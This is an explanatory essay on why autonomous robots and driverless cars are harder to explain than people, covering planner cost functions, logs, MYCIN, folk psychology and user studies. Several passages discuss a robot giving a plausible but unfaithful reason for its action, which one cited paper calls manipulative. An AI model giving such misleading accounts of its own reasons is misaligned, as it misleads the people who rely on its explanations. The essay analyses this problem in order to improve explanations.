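# Explaining the behaviour of autonomous systems to people, and why it is harder than explaining human actions

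## What a robot has to work with when asked why it acted

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a delivery robot or a driverless car, that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Users, engineers and accident investigators sometimes need to know why such a machine acted as it did, and since at least the 1990s researchers have built programs meant to explain this. People quickly explain one another's actions by citing what someone believed, wanted or intended, an everyday practice that philosophers call folk psychology. Explaining a machine's actions is harder, partly because of what the machine has on record.

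A person asked "Why did you turn left there?" in a hallway might answer that someone was coming the other way and they did not want to be in the way. This is a reason explanation, which cites a belief and a desire for which the person acted, and most listeners would ask nothing more. *Explaining robot actions* (Lomas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2012) describes a system built at Lockheed Martin that let a robot answer the same question. The robot replied, "I detected a person at the end of the hallway." This gives something like a belief but no desire, so the listener has to guess that the robot's job included keeping clear of people. If the robot had been searching the building for survivors, the same detection would have been a reason to go straight on.

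Lomas and colleagues wanted answers in human terms from a robot that represented the world and planned its movements mathematically. The calculations such a robot makes before turning left show how different its mathematics is from a human explanation.

### From sensors to motor commands

The conventional design is a chain of modules. In cars, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), perception finds and classifies objects, prediction forecasts where they will go, planning picks a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Autoware, an open-source driving program, has published the format of the messages its modules exchange. The table below draws on the *Perception Component Design*, *Planning* and *Control* parts of its documentation.

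| Stage | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Camera images, clouds of distance points from a laser scanner, radar detections |
| Detected objects | For each object, a class such as "pedestrian", a shape, a position and a velocity, with probabilities |
| Position on the map | The machine's own location, orientation and speed |
| Predicted movements | Possible future paths for each moving object, each with a probability |
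| Plan | A route, then a list of points to pass through, with a speed and an acceleration at each |
| Motor command | A steering angle, a speed, an acceleration and a rate of change of acceleration |

These entries are large. An older edition of Autoware's *Planning* allows ten predicted paths for each object and a hundred positions on each path, so one pedestrian can have a thousand predicted positions. The entries represent the person mentioned in the robot's answer as a class label with a probability.

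The choice itself happens in the planning stage, usually by comparing costs. A route planner may search a graph of locations in which, as *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot’s Navigation Plans* describes it, every connection carries an anticipated cost. A second planner then handles the next few moments of movement. Lu, in *dwb_local_planner*, documents one of these for mobile robots. The software generates plausible velocity commands, projects where each would take the robot, and passes every projected trajectory to a set of scoring functions that Lu calls critics. Each critic c gives the trajectory τ a score, the planner multiplies that score by a weight w, and the total is

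J(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ).

The robot chooses the trajectory with the lowest total. Suppose the hallway robot has critics for distance to its goal (weight 1), departure from its route (weight 2) and nearness to obstacles (weight 4). The following scores are invented and already include the weights.

| Candidate | Distance to goal | Departure from route | Nearness to obstacles | Total |
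|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 3 | 0 | 20 | 23 |
| Turn left | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| Stop | 16 | 0 | 4 | 20 |

The robot turns left because 18 is the lowest total. That is true, but it doesn't help someone standing in the hallway. To turn it into "I detected a person", someone has to work out that the 20 in the top row comes from the person, and decide that this number is worth mentioning and the other eight are not.

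Which number a robot should mention when asked "Why did you turn left there?" depends on the alternative the questioner had in mind. In a contrastive question, which has the form "why did you do this instead of that?", this alternative is called the foil, and the speaker may name it or, as here, leave it implied. If the foil is going straight on, the robot turned because of the person, since going straight would have added 16 penalty points for nearness to obstacles and removed only 11 on the other two counts. If the foil is stopping, the person isn't part of the explanation, because turning and stopping both score 4 for obstacles. The robot turned instead of stopping because a stationary robot gets no closer to its goal.

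Some software keeps enough to answer both. In ROS, a common framework for connecting robot modules, the message format *dwb_msgs/LocalPlanEvaluation.msg* can hold every trajectory that the planner evaluated, along with its scores. But it can only hold trajectories that the planner generated. If the planner never considered waiting around the corner until the person had gone, there is no score to look up when someone asks why the robot did not wait there.

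The record also contains the weights without the reasons for them. With an obstacle weight of 2 instead of 4, going straight on would win, at 13 against 16 for the left turn, even with the person still in the hallway. An engineer picked the 4, perhaps after an afternoon of trial runs.

Designers can make a robot's actions easier to explain by having it record its reasons as it acts. The current version of Autoware, for example, includes "planning factors", entries designed to record why a module stops, slows, shifts or turns the vehicle. But each module publishes its own factors, so the reasons available depend a good deal on how programmers divided the planner into modules.

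### What a log contains

A log is the machine's stored record of its inputs, internal states and actions. Developers mostly keep logs to find bugs. Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, proposed using them as the robot's memory. Their CoBots, service robots that fetch objects and escort visitors at Carnegie Mellon University, exchange messages on more than 50 topics at 60 hertz. If every topic runs at that rate, a two-second turn produces some 6,000 messages.

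The messages range from battery voltage and wheel encoder readings to the name of the current task. They differ in level of abstraction, which is how much detail a description keeps. "The steering angle was 0.3 radians", "it followed the left-hand path", "it avoided a person" and "it was taking a book to the lab" can all be true of the same second.

Perera and Veloso worked near the top of this range. A user could ask for the farthest the robot had travelled to deliver a book, and the robot would translate the question into a query for the maximum distance over all book deliveries. They tested the method on 133 questions, all about time and distance. The robot started with no vocabulary and asked for help with phrases it could not match, and by the end it handled about five questions in seven without help or error. The method suits such questions because programmers had already filed each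 errand under headings that an ordinary person would use, such as the kind of task, the object and the destination, but none of those headings covers why the robot swerved.

A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its rule for acting from training rather than from a programmer, and it leaves less to draw on when explaining an action. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes an early example, ALVINN, which steered a vehicle in 1989. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 units, a laser range image of 8 by 32 and one unit of feedback on road brightness. Twenty-nine hidden units connected these to 46 output units. A complete record of one steering decision is therefore about 1,300 numbers, and no designer assigned any of the 29 hidden values to represent a road edge or a parked car. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software,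 finds that newer systems that go directly from raw sensor data to a plan also lack an explicit list of perceived objects and are harder to explain.

Modular systems lose information too. As Kapse points out, an object detector typically passes on only a box and a class label. If the person in the hallway had been waving the robot back, a planner that received only the box and the word "pedestrian" would have had no record of the gesture.

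A good log lets an engineer check whether an explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation cites what produced the behaviour, even if it is hard to understand. In the hallway case, the engineer can delete the person from the input, score the candidates again and see whether the robot still turns left. If it does, "I detected a person" was a plausible explanation but not a faithful one. Nobody can rerun a human pedestrian's decision this way, so a robot's explanation is easier to check in this respect.

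### Explaining a prediction and explaining conduct

Much research on explaining artificial intelligence deals with a single output of a model, such as identifying stripes as the reason a program classified a picture as a zebra. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, argue that a robot presents a different problem. They imagine a user who asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Pointing to the part of the camera image that mattered most would not help this user. The robot might instead explain something that happened hours earlier, such as the user's younger brother drinking the cold one that morning, or steps it has not yet taken, such as pouring a warm one over ice.

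Sakai and Nagai also formalise this. A plan π is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The user can ask "why π?" or "why not π̂?", where π̂ is the foil, about the whole plan or one step. The robot needs to give an explanation when its plan differs from the one it estimates the user expects. The explanation is whatever information would change the user's understanding of the situation so that they would also arrive at π. Reciting π does not explain it, because someone watching the robot go to the pantry can already see where it is going.

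On this definition, a good explanation depends partly on what the listener already believes, which a record of the robot's sensors and motors does not contain. The causes of the robot's behaviour are also spread out in time. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026) locates them in sequences of decisions, with noise and uncertainty throughout. A robot may turn left at noon because it wrongly classified a door as closed at 11:55, and a search of the log around noon would miss that error.

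### Early expert systems

One early approach was to print out the program's reasoning. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, drew its conclusions from if-then rules that its builders had collected from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it explained its reasoning. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. The program then printed the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established, and the conclusion that the missing fact would support. Typing WHY again showed the goal which that conclusion served, and typing HOW showed the rules behind an established fact. To produce these explanations, the program kept a tree of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried, and recorded why any rule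 had failed.

These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since the program printed the rules it was using, but they were not enough for students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes an attempt to teach medicine from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule but had no access to the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The order of its questions was often just as opaque. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it often considered one hypothesis before another because somebody had entered that rule first.

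Neches, Swartout and Moore, in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, traced such failures to people building these programs without explicitly including the knowledge and reasoning behind the design. The unexplained obstacle weight of 4 in the hallway is a similar gap. Replaying the sum would reproduce the decision exactly but wouldn't explain why anyone thought that much caution was right.

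### Explainable agency

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) set out what a machine would need to explain itself better. They define explainable agency as an autonomous agent's general ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. They have in mind agents such as a military robot that plans a mission, carries it out with little or no contact, and then answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing. They think accounting for a whole mission afterwards is far harder than explaining single choices as they arise, as a program that recommends films might do, but they don't measure the difference.

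They ask for four abilities. The agent should be able to:

- explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred one;
- report what it did at different levels of abstraction, and relate those actions to its inferences, goals and plans;
- explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and say on request what it would have done in other situations;
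- convey all of this in human concepts, that is, in terms of beliefs, goals and familiar activities.

An agent that can explain its actions must represent its situation, its options and its criteria for choosing in a form that can support an explanation. It also needs an episodic memory, a stored history of what it considered, what it did and what went wrong. Finally, it must be able to interpret a question, find the relevant part of that history and report it in a way people can understand. Langley and colleagues would judge the result both by people's ratings of the answers and by whether people can afterwards predict what the agent will do. The prediction test is harder to pass with an answer that is merely pleasant.

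In 2017 they knew of no system with all four abilities. The closest work they found was by Johnson in 1994 and van Lent and colleagues in 2004, whose agents for air combat and small-unit tactics could give reasons on request and answer questions about what might have happened otherwise. But those agents reacted using stored knowledge and did not generate plans. The hallway robot would have some of these abilities. Its planner can store alternatives with their scores, and a log like the CoBots' would let it report on errands as well as wheel speeds.

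The robot would struggle to explain its decisions in human concepts. Langley and colleagues require an agent only to present its decisions in terms of beliefs and goals, not to compute with them. Somebody therefore has to write the step that turns "nearness to obstacles, 20 against 4" into "I did not want to get in that person's way", and has to decide whether a weighted sum justifies the robot in talking about what it wants.

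## The theoretical argument that robots are harder to explain

When someone turns left to let a colleague pass, both they and anyone who asks about it think of the turn in terms of what the person saw and wanted, so the explanation needs no translation. The theoretical argument that robots are harder to explain starts from the fact that someone has to write that translation step for a robot, and it draws on psychologists' findings about how people explain one another.

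### How people explain intentional action

The psychologist Bertram Malle has developed a detailed theory of how people explain behaviour. *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) provides a manual, based on that theory, for classifying the explanations people give in ordinary speech. The coder first decides whether the explainer regards the behaviour as intentional. Anne's yawning in a lecture is unintentional, and it would be odd to ask what she was yawning for. The explanation "she hadn't gotten enough sleep" is therefore mechanistic, meaning that it cites the prior events or processes that caused the behaviour.

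Malle sorts explanations of intentional actions into three modes:

- A reason is something the agent had in mind when deciding to act. Why did Jarron give in? He wanted to end the argument.
- The causal history of a reason is whatever led the agent to have that reason. Jarron gave in because he is good-natured. He did not think "I am good-natured, therefore I should give in", but his good nature may be why he wanted the argument to end.
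- An enabling factor explains how the agent managed to do what they intended. Phoebe got all her work done because she had a lot of coffee, which does not explain why she was trying to finish it.

Reasons can be desires, beliefs or what Malle calls valuings, such as liking the music. A consideration counts as a reason only if the agent was at least dimly aware of it and regarded it as reasonable grounds for acting. Malle suggests checking this by adding "and that was her reason for choosing to" to the explanation. Eating too many cherries fails this check as an explanation for a stomach ache, because people don't choose to have one.

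The hallway robot's left turn partly fits the scheme. "It saw a person and wanted to keep clear" has the form of a reason, "an engineer set the obstacle weight to 4" looks like causal history, and "the side corridor was wide enough" is an enabling factor. But it is unclear what in a planner would count as being aware of a consideration or regarding it as grounds for acting. If nothing does, the turn should be explained by causes rather than reasons, as a yawn is.

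Listeners infer whether a behaviour was intentional from whether it is explained with a reason or a cause. Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, had one group of students rate how intentional 20 behaviours were and another group explain them. The ratings predicted almost perfectly whether the second group would give reasons or causes (r = .93). A further study gave people explanations of two ambiguous behaviours, including "Anne drove above the speed limit". People judged the behaviour intentional if they read a reason and unintentional if they read a cause. If this carries over to machines, an engineer who programs a driverless car to give a reason for speeding also leads passengers to think it sped on purpose.

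Malle's scheme covers the kinds of thing an explanation can cite, but not which of many true things a speaker should mention. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, partly to answer that question. Explanations are contrastive, which is why the hallway robot needs a different answer for each foil. They are also selective, in that listeners rarely expect the complete cause and speakers pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, with predictable biases. Finally, they are social, because speakers fit what they say to what they think the listener already believes. Miller adds that citing a probability usually works less well than citing a cause. By that standard, "there was a pedestrian" is a better explanation than "the classifier returned pedestrian with probability 0.93",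 though the second is closer to what the system logged.

These findings are about how people explain things to each other. Miller recommends applying them to machines, and complains that researchers in artificial intelligence have mostly relied on their own sense of what a good explanation is. Miller thinks the experts who best understand a decision-making program are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it will help anyone else.

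### The argument in steps

Put together with what a robot has on record, these accounts support the following argument.

1. When one person explains an action to another, both already have the concepts of belief and desire, so the speaker only has to say which belief and which desire.
2. A robot computes its decision over quantities such as costs, weights and probabilities, and these need not correspond to beliefs or desires.
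3. Whoever explains the decision must therefore choose a level of abstraction at which to describe it.
4. A low-level description is faithful, but most listeners cannot understand it.
5. Listeners can understand a high-level description, but it may be false.
6. So explaining a robot's action requires a choice that explaining a person's action usually does not, and the choice puts either intelligibility or truth at risk.

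The danger in premise 5 is easy to miss because a false description can fit everything the listener has seen. Suppose the hallway robot explains its left turn by saying "I did not want to get in that person's way", but its obstacle critic scores only how close each trajectory comes to an obstacle of any kind. If a cardboard box of the same size stood in the person's place, the scores would be the same and the robot would still turn left. "I kept clear of an obstacle" would therefore be an accurate explanation. From the explanation it gave, a listener will conclude that the robot shows people some consideration, which nothing in the calculation represents.

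That duller sentence also shows that premises 4 and 5 are slightly oversimplified. A robot's behaviour can be described at many levels between a steering angle and a wish, and a designer may find one in the middle that is both true and easy to understand. A faithful low-level description can also be incomplete, as the unexplained obstacle weight showed.

The argument doesn't apply to every robot, because premise 2 is worded as "need not". Some programs compute their decisions from explicit beliefs and goals, which an explainer can report directly. Premise 3 doesn't apply to people in the same way, although they can also describe an action at different levels. Someone in a hallway can say "I was stepping aside" or "I was on my way to lunch", but both sentences use concepts that speaker and listener already share, and the speaker doesn't have to work out whether "stepping aside" fairly describes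 some sum.

### Finding, selecting and translating causes

To explain an action, someone has to find its causes, select the ones worth mentioning, and put them in terms the listener knows. How much harder this is for a robot's action than for a human's depends on the step.

The causes of a robot's behaviour are usually easier to find than those of a person's, since engineers can search the robot's log and rerun its decision with one input changed, but they cannot find every cause this way. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera had made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a bump the car could not observe threw it off the road. The car's log would presumably contain the misread limit and the speed. It would have no entry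 for the bump, and perhaps none for the debris. Investigators would have to find those by examining the road and the car, as they would after a human driver's crash. With a learned controller such as ALVINN, even a complete log may be hard to interpret.

Selecting causes is harder with a robot, mainly because the robot and the listener know so little about each other. People in a hallway share a rough sense of what is normal, so a speaker can usually guess what the questioner had expected instead. A robot's log doesn't help it make that guess. Thellman and Ziemke point out in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that people need to judge what a robot knows about its surroundings from its sensors in order to understand it, and that most people who deal with robots may not understand those sensors well. Someone who wrongly assumes that a robot detected a glass door will ask why it drove into a door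 it could see, and a good answer has to correct that assumption first. Once it is clear which alternative the questioner expected, though, a planner that saved its scores for both options can find the relevant difference by subtraction, which few people could do for their own choices.

The causes of a robot's behaviour are plainly harder to put in familiar terms than those of a person's. A person already answers in the listener's vocabulary. For the robot, someone must decide whether a penalty of 20 against 4 amounts to wanting to keep clear, and must then be able to defend that decision against cases like the cardboard box. Designers can at least reuse this work, since a phrase that fits the obstacle critic will keep fitting it until someone changes the critic.

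### People misreport their own causes

One might object that this argument overestimates people, who are often wrong about why they acted. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

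In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The eight pairs meant to prompt particular answers, such as Tide, doubled the average frequency of those answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the pairs but almost never cited them when explaining their answers. They gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide." Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by observing how they made it, so they are right when the true cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

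Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the results don't imply people can never report accurately. Follow-up research stalled, partly because nobody could establish when a report drew on introspection.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, avoided this problem by getting people to explain choices they had not made. Eighty participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive. In some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants caught only 27.5% of the swaps. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, sometimes praising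 the eyes or the nose. Johansson and colleagues compared 163 of these explanations with 228 from trials without a swap, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences.

On this view, robots should be easier to explain than people because they keep logs, and the causes of their behaviour are indeed easier to find. The experimenters could expose the false reasons only because they had kept track of the photographs, and a log gives an engineer a similar record. But the stocking shoppers' answers would have satisfied nearly anyone who asked, which suggests that people are easy to explain partly because listeners accept a plausible reason without checking it. Programmers could make a robot give equally plausible answers, but false ones would be harder to excuse because the programmers could have checked them against the log. To give true answers, they would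 still have to put the logged causes into words.

### Brains can be described in technical data too

The argument may also seem unfair because it compares the robot's arithmetic with the person's reasons. A full record of a person's brain activity would be no more use to a listener than a table of trajectories. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) imagines a town council that bans buildings above a certain height. Scanning each member's brain at crucial moments before the vote would be far less useful than noting the two or three considerations that influenced the majority, such as a wish to protect the area's recreational facilities. Zerilli regards human reasoning as opaque in the same way as a neural network, and sees little sense in holding the two to radically different standards of explanation.

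This does show that robots are not hard to explain because their technical data is on record. Nobody has to explain a robot's behaviour from the log, just as nobody explains a person's actions from a brain scan. But the councillors can state their considerations themselves, and their listeners have a lifetime of practice in judging whether such statements are believable. Malle gives the example of Anne, who tells Ben that she went to the kitchen to get water for his plants. Without any special knowledge, Ben can object that she has never cared about his plants, that they aren't dry, or that it is four in the morning.

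If a household robot gave the same answer, a visitor might not know whether four in the morning is an odd time for it to water plants. People also treat one another as authorities on their own reasons, so they usually find out why someone did something by asking. A reason that a programmer has written for a robot lacks that authority and needs testing. A person's behaviour therefore already has a high-level description that others know how to check, but someone has to construct one for a robot. This difference may well shrink as people get used to particular robots.

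### Dennett on when talk of beliefs is legitimate

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would question whether there is any further fact for a high-level description to get wrong. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. There are three ways to go about it:

- From the physical stance, one works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This could succeed in principle but would be hopelessly laborious.
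- From the design stance, one works from what each part is for and assumes that it will do its job. The parts can be large or small, from strategy-generators down to transistors, so this stance has levels of abstraction of its own.
- From the intentional stance, one asks what the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals and the information it has.

Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine much like an intelligent human player. It does not matter to him whether we call what we ascribe to the machine beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots", since the predictions are the same. On this view, the decision to talk this way is pragmatic, and we may say that the hallway robot "wants to keep clear of people" if that predicts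 what it does.

But by Dennett's own test, the box counts against the description "it wants to keep clear of people", which doesn't predict the robot's turn around the box. "It wants to keep clear of obstacles" predicts both that turn and the turn around a person. So a high-level description can still be wrong, and on Dennett's view it is wrong when it fails to predict what the robot does. Someone who wants to know whether a robot's stated reason is acceptable should look for situations in which it would predict the wrong action.

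Robots that misbehave, which are the ones people are likely to ask about, pose a further difficulty. Predictions from the intentional stance assume that the machine is well designed and working properly, and Dennett says that malfunctions can be predicted only from the physical stance. The intentional stance can still explain some odd behaviour, because the information we ascribe to a machine can include misinformation. For example, a robot that takes a detour because it wrongly classified an open door as closed is acting sensibly on a false belief. But if a robot swerves because of a loose cable, citing its beliefs or goals doesn't help. Dennett allows for this by matching the stance to the job: someone playing against a machine takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. A person who asks why a robot hit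 a wall may expect an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals but need a physical one.

### Whether a robot should explain itself in mental terms

Even if a designer can often find a belief and a desire that predict what the robot does, that may not settle whether the robot should cite them when it explains itself. Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that it should. As Miller summarises their case, people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, and so will expect explanations in the same framework they use for human behaviour. Some evidence supports this, including *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), a study of self-driving cars in which participants preferred teleological explanations, which cite the purpose the behaviour served. People can also understand such explanations without learning about planners or critics.

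Zerilli argues that explanations by belief and desire can be highly idealised, and unfaithful to the underlying computation, provided they reliably track what the system does. Someone who learns that a parole-scoring program treats a sibling's conviction for union picketing as a sign of criminality knows enough to challenge its decision in law, even if they know nothing about its artificial neurons. Zerilli also requires the explanation to be short and to have the structure of a reason, because one could predict an agent's every move by simulating it and still not understand any of them. This is persuasive for parole and loans, where the person affected mainly wants to know whether the decision was justified. But someone sharing a pavement with a robot also needs to know what it will do next, and an idealisation that is usually right may fail when it matters.

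*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) takes the opposite view, that a social robot's explanations must accurately represent how the system operates, including the purposes and norms the robot cites. If a robot hurts someone and says it was just trying to help, when nothing in its design represents helping, the paper calls the explanation "crass and manipulative". It also describes a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped at a dropped kerb to wait for the crossing light and trapped a student in a wheelchair at the street corner. The robot's designers promised to change its map. If the robot had apologised for being in the way, the student might reasonably have expected it to move, even though it had no representation of blocking anyone.

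Arnold and colleagues are quite willing for robots to cite purposes and norms, provided these did some work in the decision. They give the example of a robot that shops for its owner. The shop has a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot can afford one but not both. Its goal is to leave holding as many objects as possible, subject to a rule against shoplifting, which they write as

∀x. G ¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore).

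G means "now and at every later time", so the rule forbids the robot from ever being outside the shop holding something it has not bought. The rule has a higher priority than the goal, so the robot will not break it for any number of extra objects. If the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch, it can truthfully say that taking the watch as well would have been shoplifting, because the rule is part of its calculation and without it the robot would have had reason to take both.

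De Graaf and Malle are concerned with the form of an explanation, and Arnold and colleagues with whether it is true, so a robot like this one could satisfy them all. Their positions conflict when a robot's design contains nothing that corresponds to the words in the explanation. Even then, a designer can often keep the form of a reason and limit its content to distinctions the robot actually computes. The hallway robot could say, "There was something in front of me, and I try to keep clear of obstacles." This still includes a belief and something like a desire, and the box is not a counterexample to it.

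Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, proposes a different compromise, in which it is ethical for people to attribute intentions to machines as long as the machines are clearly artificial. This condition helps prevent people from mistaking a robot for something with a mind like theirs. But an obviously mechanical robot can give a false account of why it turned left as easily as a lifelike one can, so the condition does less to prevent people from believing such accounts.

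Having a robot report only technical facts may not avoid the dispute, because listeners tend to attribute mental states to it anyway. Jacovi and colleagues call this anthropomorphic bias, and cite a well-known 1944 experiment in which people attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes. They also cite a 2021 study in which both computer science students and people with no training read human-like thinking into a program's explanations. Participants did this even when the explanations gave no justification for the program's decisions, and more strongly when the explanations were in ordinary language.

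Jacovi and colleagues argue that a listener needs to know how the system represented the situation, what caused that representation, and what else affected the outcome. If the explanation leaves one of these out, the listener may fill it in wrongly. Suppose that after the crash into the wall an investigator says only that the car was doing 50 in a 20 zone. This is true and uses no mental terms, but many people would assume that a human driver who did that had ignored the sign, and they may conclude the same about the car. To prevent this, the investigator has to say that the software took the limit to be 50, which is very close to saying what the car believed. The investigator also has to mention the bump, or the listener may suppose that the car steered itself off the road.

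As a remedy, Jacovi and colleagues propose giving the whole causal story and letting people ask about cases in which one of the causes is different. They based this on a comparison of existing explanation methods with what psychologists know about listeners, and did not test it on people dealing with a robot. Arnold and colleagues would reject their standard for a successful explanation, which is that nothing the listener later observes contradicts the understanding they took from it. Faithfulness helps to meet this standard but is not necessary. For example, someone told "I did not want to get in that person's way" could watch the robot go round people for weeks without seeing anything to contradict the explanation, unless they also saw it go round a box.

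## How people explain robots and what they ask them

Jacovi and colleagues expected listeners to read mental states into almost any account of a machine, however technical. One way to test this is to show people a robot or a driverless car doing something and ask them why it did it. Several research groups have done so since 2017, and their participants mostly cited the machine's goals and what it had noticed, much as they would for a person. Researchers have also asked people what they would want a robot to tell them, and "why did you do that?" made up a smaller part of their answers than one might expect.

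### Explaining a car in traffic

Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues made 14 animations of traffic for *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*. Each lasts 5 to 15 seconds and shows the road from above, with one car in blue. In one, the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians at a crossing. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck.

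Fifty-four people each watched seven of the animations, knowing where the blue car was heading, and wrote four responses to each. The prompts asked them to:

- describe what the car did;
- explain why it took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal" (the teleological prompt);
- explain how the scenario had influenced the car to act as it did (the mechanistic prompt);
- describe changes to the scenario that would make the car act differently (the counterfactual prompt).

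A second group of 382 people rated the 986 usable responses to the last three prompts. Each rater watched one animation, read 13 explanations of it, and rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each one was on five-point scales. These three ratings agreed so closely that Gyevnar and colleagues averaged them into one quality score. Raters also judged how far each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions.

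Explanations from the mechanistic and teleological prompts scored higher than those from the counterfactual prompt, with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09. Both effects were statistically reliable but small compared with the differences between individual answers. For the car at the crossing, an answer about obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe averaged 4.8, while "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing" averaged 2.

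It was somewhat surprising that counterfactuals did poorly, because in 2023 Celar and Byrne had found the opposite with a program that decided whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Their participants were more satisfied when told that a driver would have been under the limit after three units than when told that five units had put the driver over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people see such a program as following a simple rule, but see a car in traffic as an agent with purposes.

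The wording of the counterfactual prompt may also have mattered. It called for changes to the situation, which produces sentences like "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped". A counterfactual like "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit them" gives the purpose of the stop, but the prompt did not call for that kind. The teleological prompt was itself a contrastive question, about why the car did this over something else. So the result is no reason to doubt that people want to know why a machine did one thing instead of another.

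Asking writers for purposes did not produce better explanations than asking them for causes. But whichever prompt the writer had answered, raters gave higher scores to explanations that they thought dealt with the car's goals. That judgement predicted quality better than whether an explanation mentioned other road users, the road layout or traffic law, and it was also the best predictor of trust.

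However, the same person gave both ratings, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it generously on everything. Unlike the writers, the raters did not know where the blue car was going, so they may have learned something new from an explanation that mentioned the car's goal.

People also mentioned purposes when asked only for a description. Of the 361 responses to that prompt, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let". The most common was "wait to", which a stricter count might leave out.

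Half of the writers saw the blue car described throughout as a "self-driving car", and the other half saw it described only as a "car". The label made no measurable difference to the quality of their explanations (p = .44) or to how much the explanations seemed to deal with goals (p = .40). A Bayesian comparison gave evidence that the label had no effect. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that designers lose nothing by explaining a machine in terms of its purposes.

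But the label varied only for the writers. All the raters read "the self-driving car" when they judged how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation of its behaviour was. The result therefore shows that people write much the same explanation whether or not they are told that the car drives itself. It doesn't show that listeners accept explanations that cite a purpose as readily for a machine as for a person. Some of the writers who read only "car" may not have pictured a driver either, since they saw only a blue car from above.

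### Robots and people compared

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 university students pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Captions described eight behaviours, half of them good and half bad, such as mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning the cake and lying about having cooked the dinner. The students used seven-point scales to rate how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible they found seven kinds of cause, including a conscious goal, a passing state and a personality trait.

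The two groups gave very similar answers. The average rating for intentionality was 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. Thellman and colleagues report no reliable difference in 46 of 58 comparisons between causes, although seven causes and eight behaviours would give only 56 comparisons. Nine of the twelve reliable differences concerned goals or personality traits. For five of the eight behaviours, students thought personality explained the person's behaviour better than the robot's. This may be partly because the Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait".

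The differences over goals matter more for explanation. Students thought it unlikely that either the robot or the person would break a glass on purpose, but they found a conscious goal somewhat more plausible for the robot (2.5) than for the person (1.6). The ratings for burning the cake were similar (2.3 and 1.4). Thellman and colleagues say in their results section that students saw the robot's bad behaviour as less intentional than the person's, but in their discussion they say more intentional. Their averages support the discussion. The robot's good behaviour scored lower than the person's (5.00 against 5.40) while the overall averages were nearly equal, so its bad behaviour must have scored higher, at about 3.3 against 2.9. A robot that drops a glass may therefore have to explain that it was an accident, whereas most people would assume this of a person.

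These students rated causes that the researchers had supplied. In 2019, de Graaf and Malle studied the explanations that people themselves give for robots' behaviour. People spontaneously apply the same tools of folk psychology to robots as to humans, according to Thellman and de Graaf's summary of the finding in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*. De Graaf and Malle also needed a category that is not used for explanations of people, to cover answers that cite the robot's programming.

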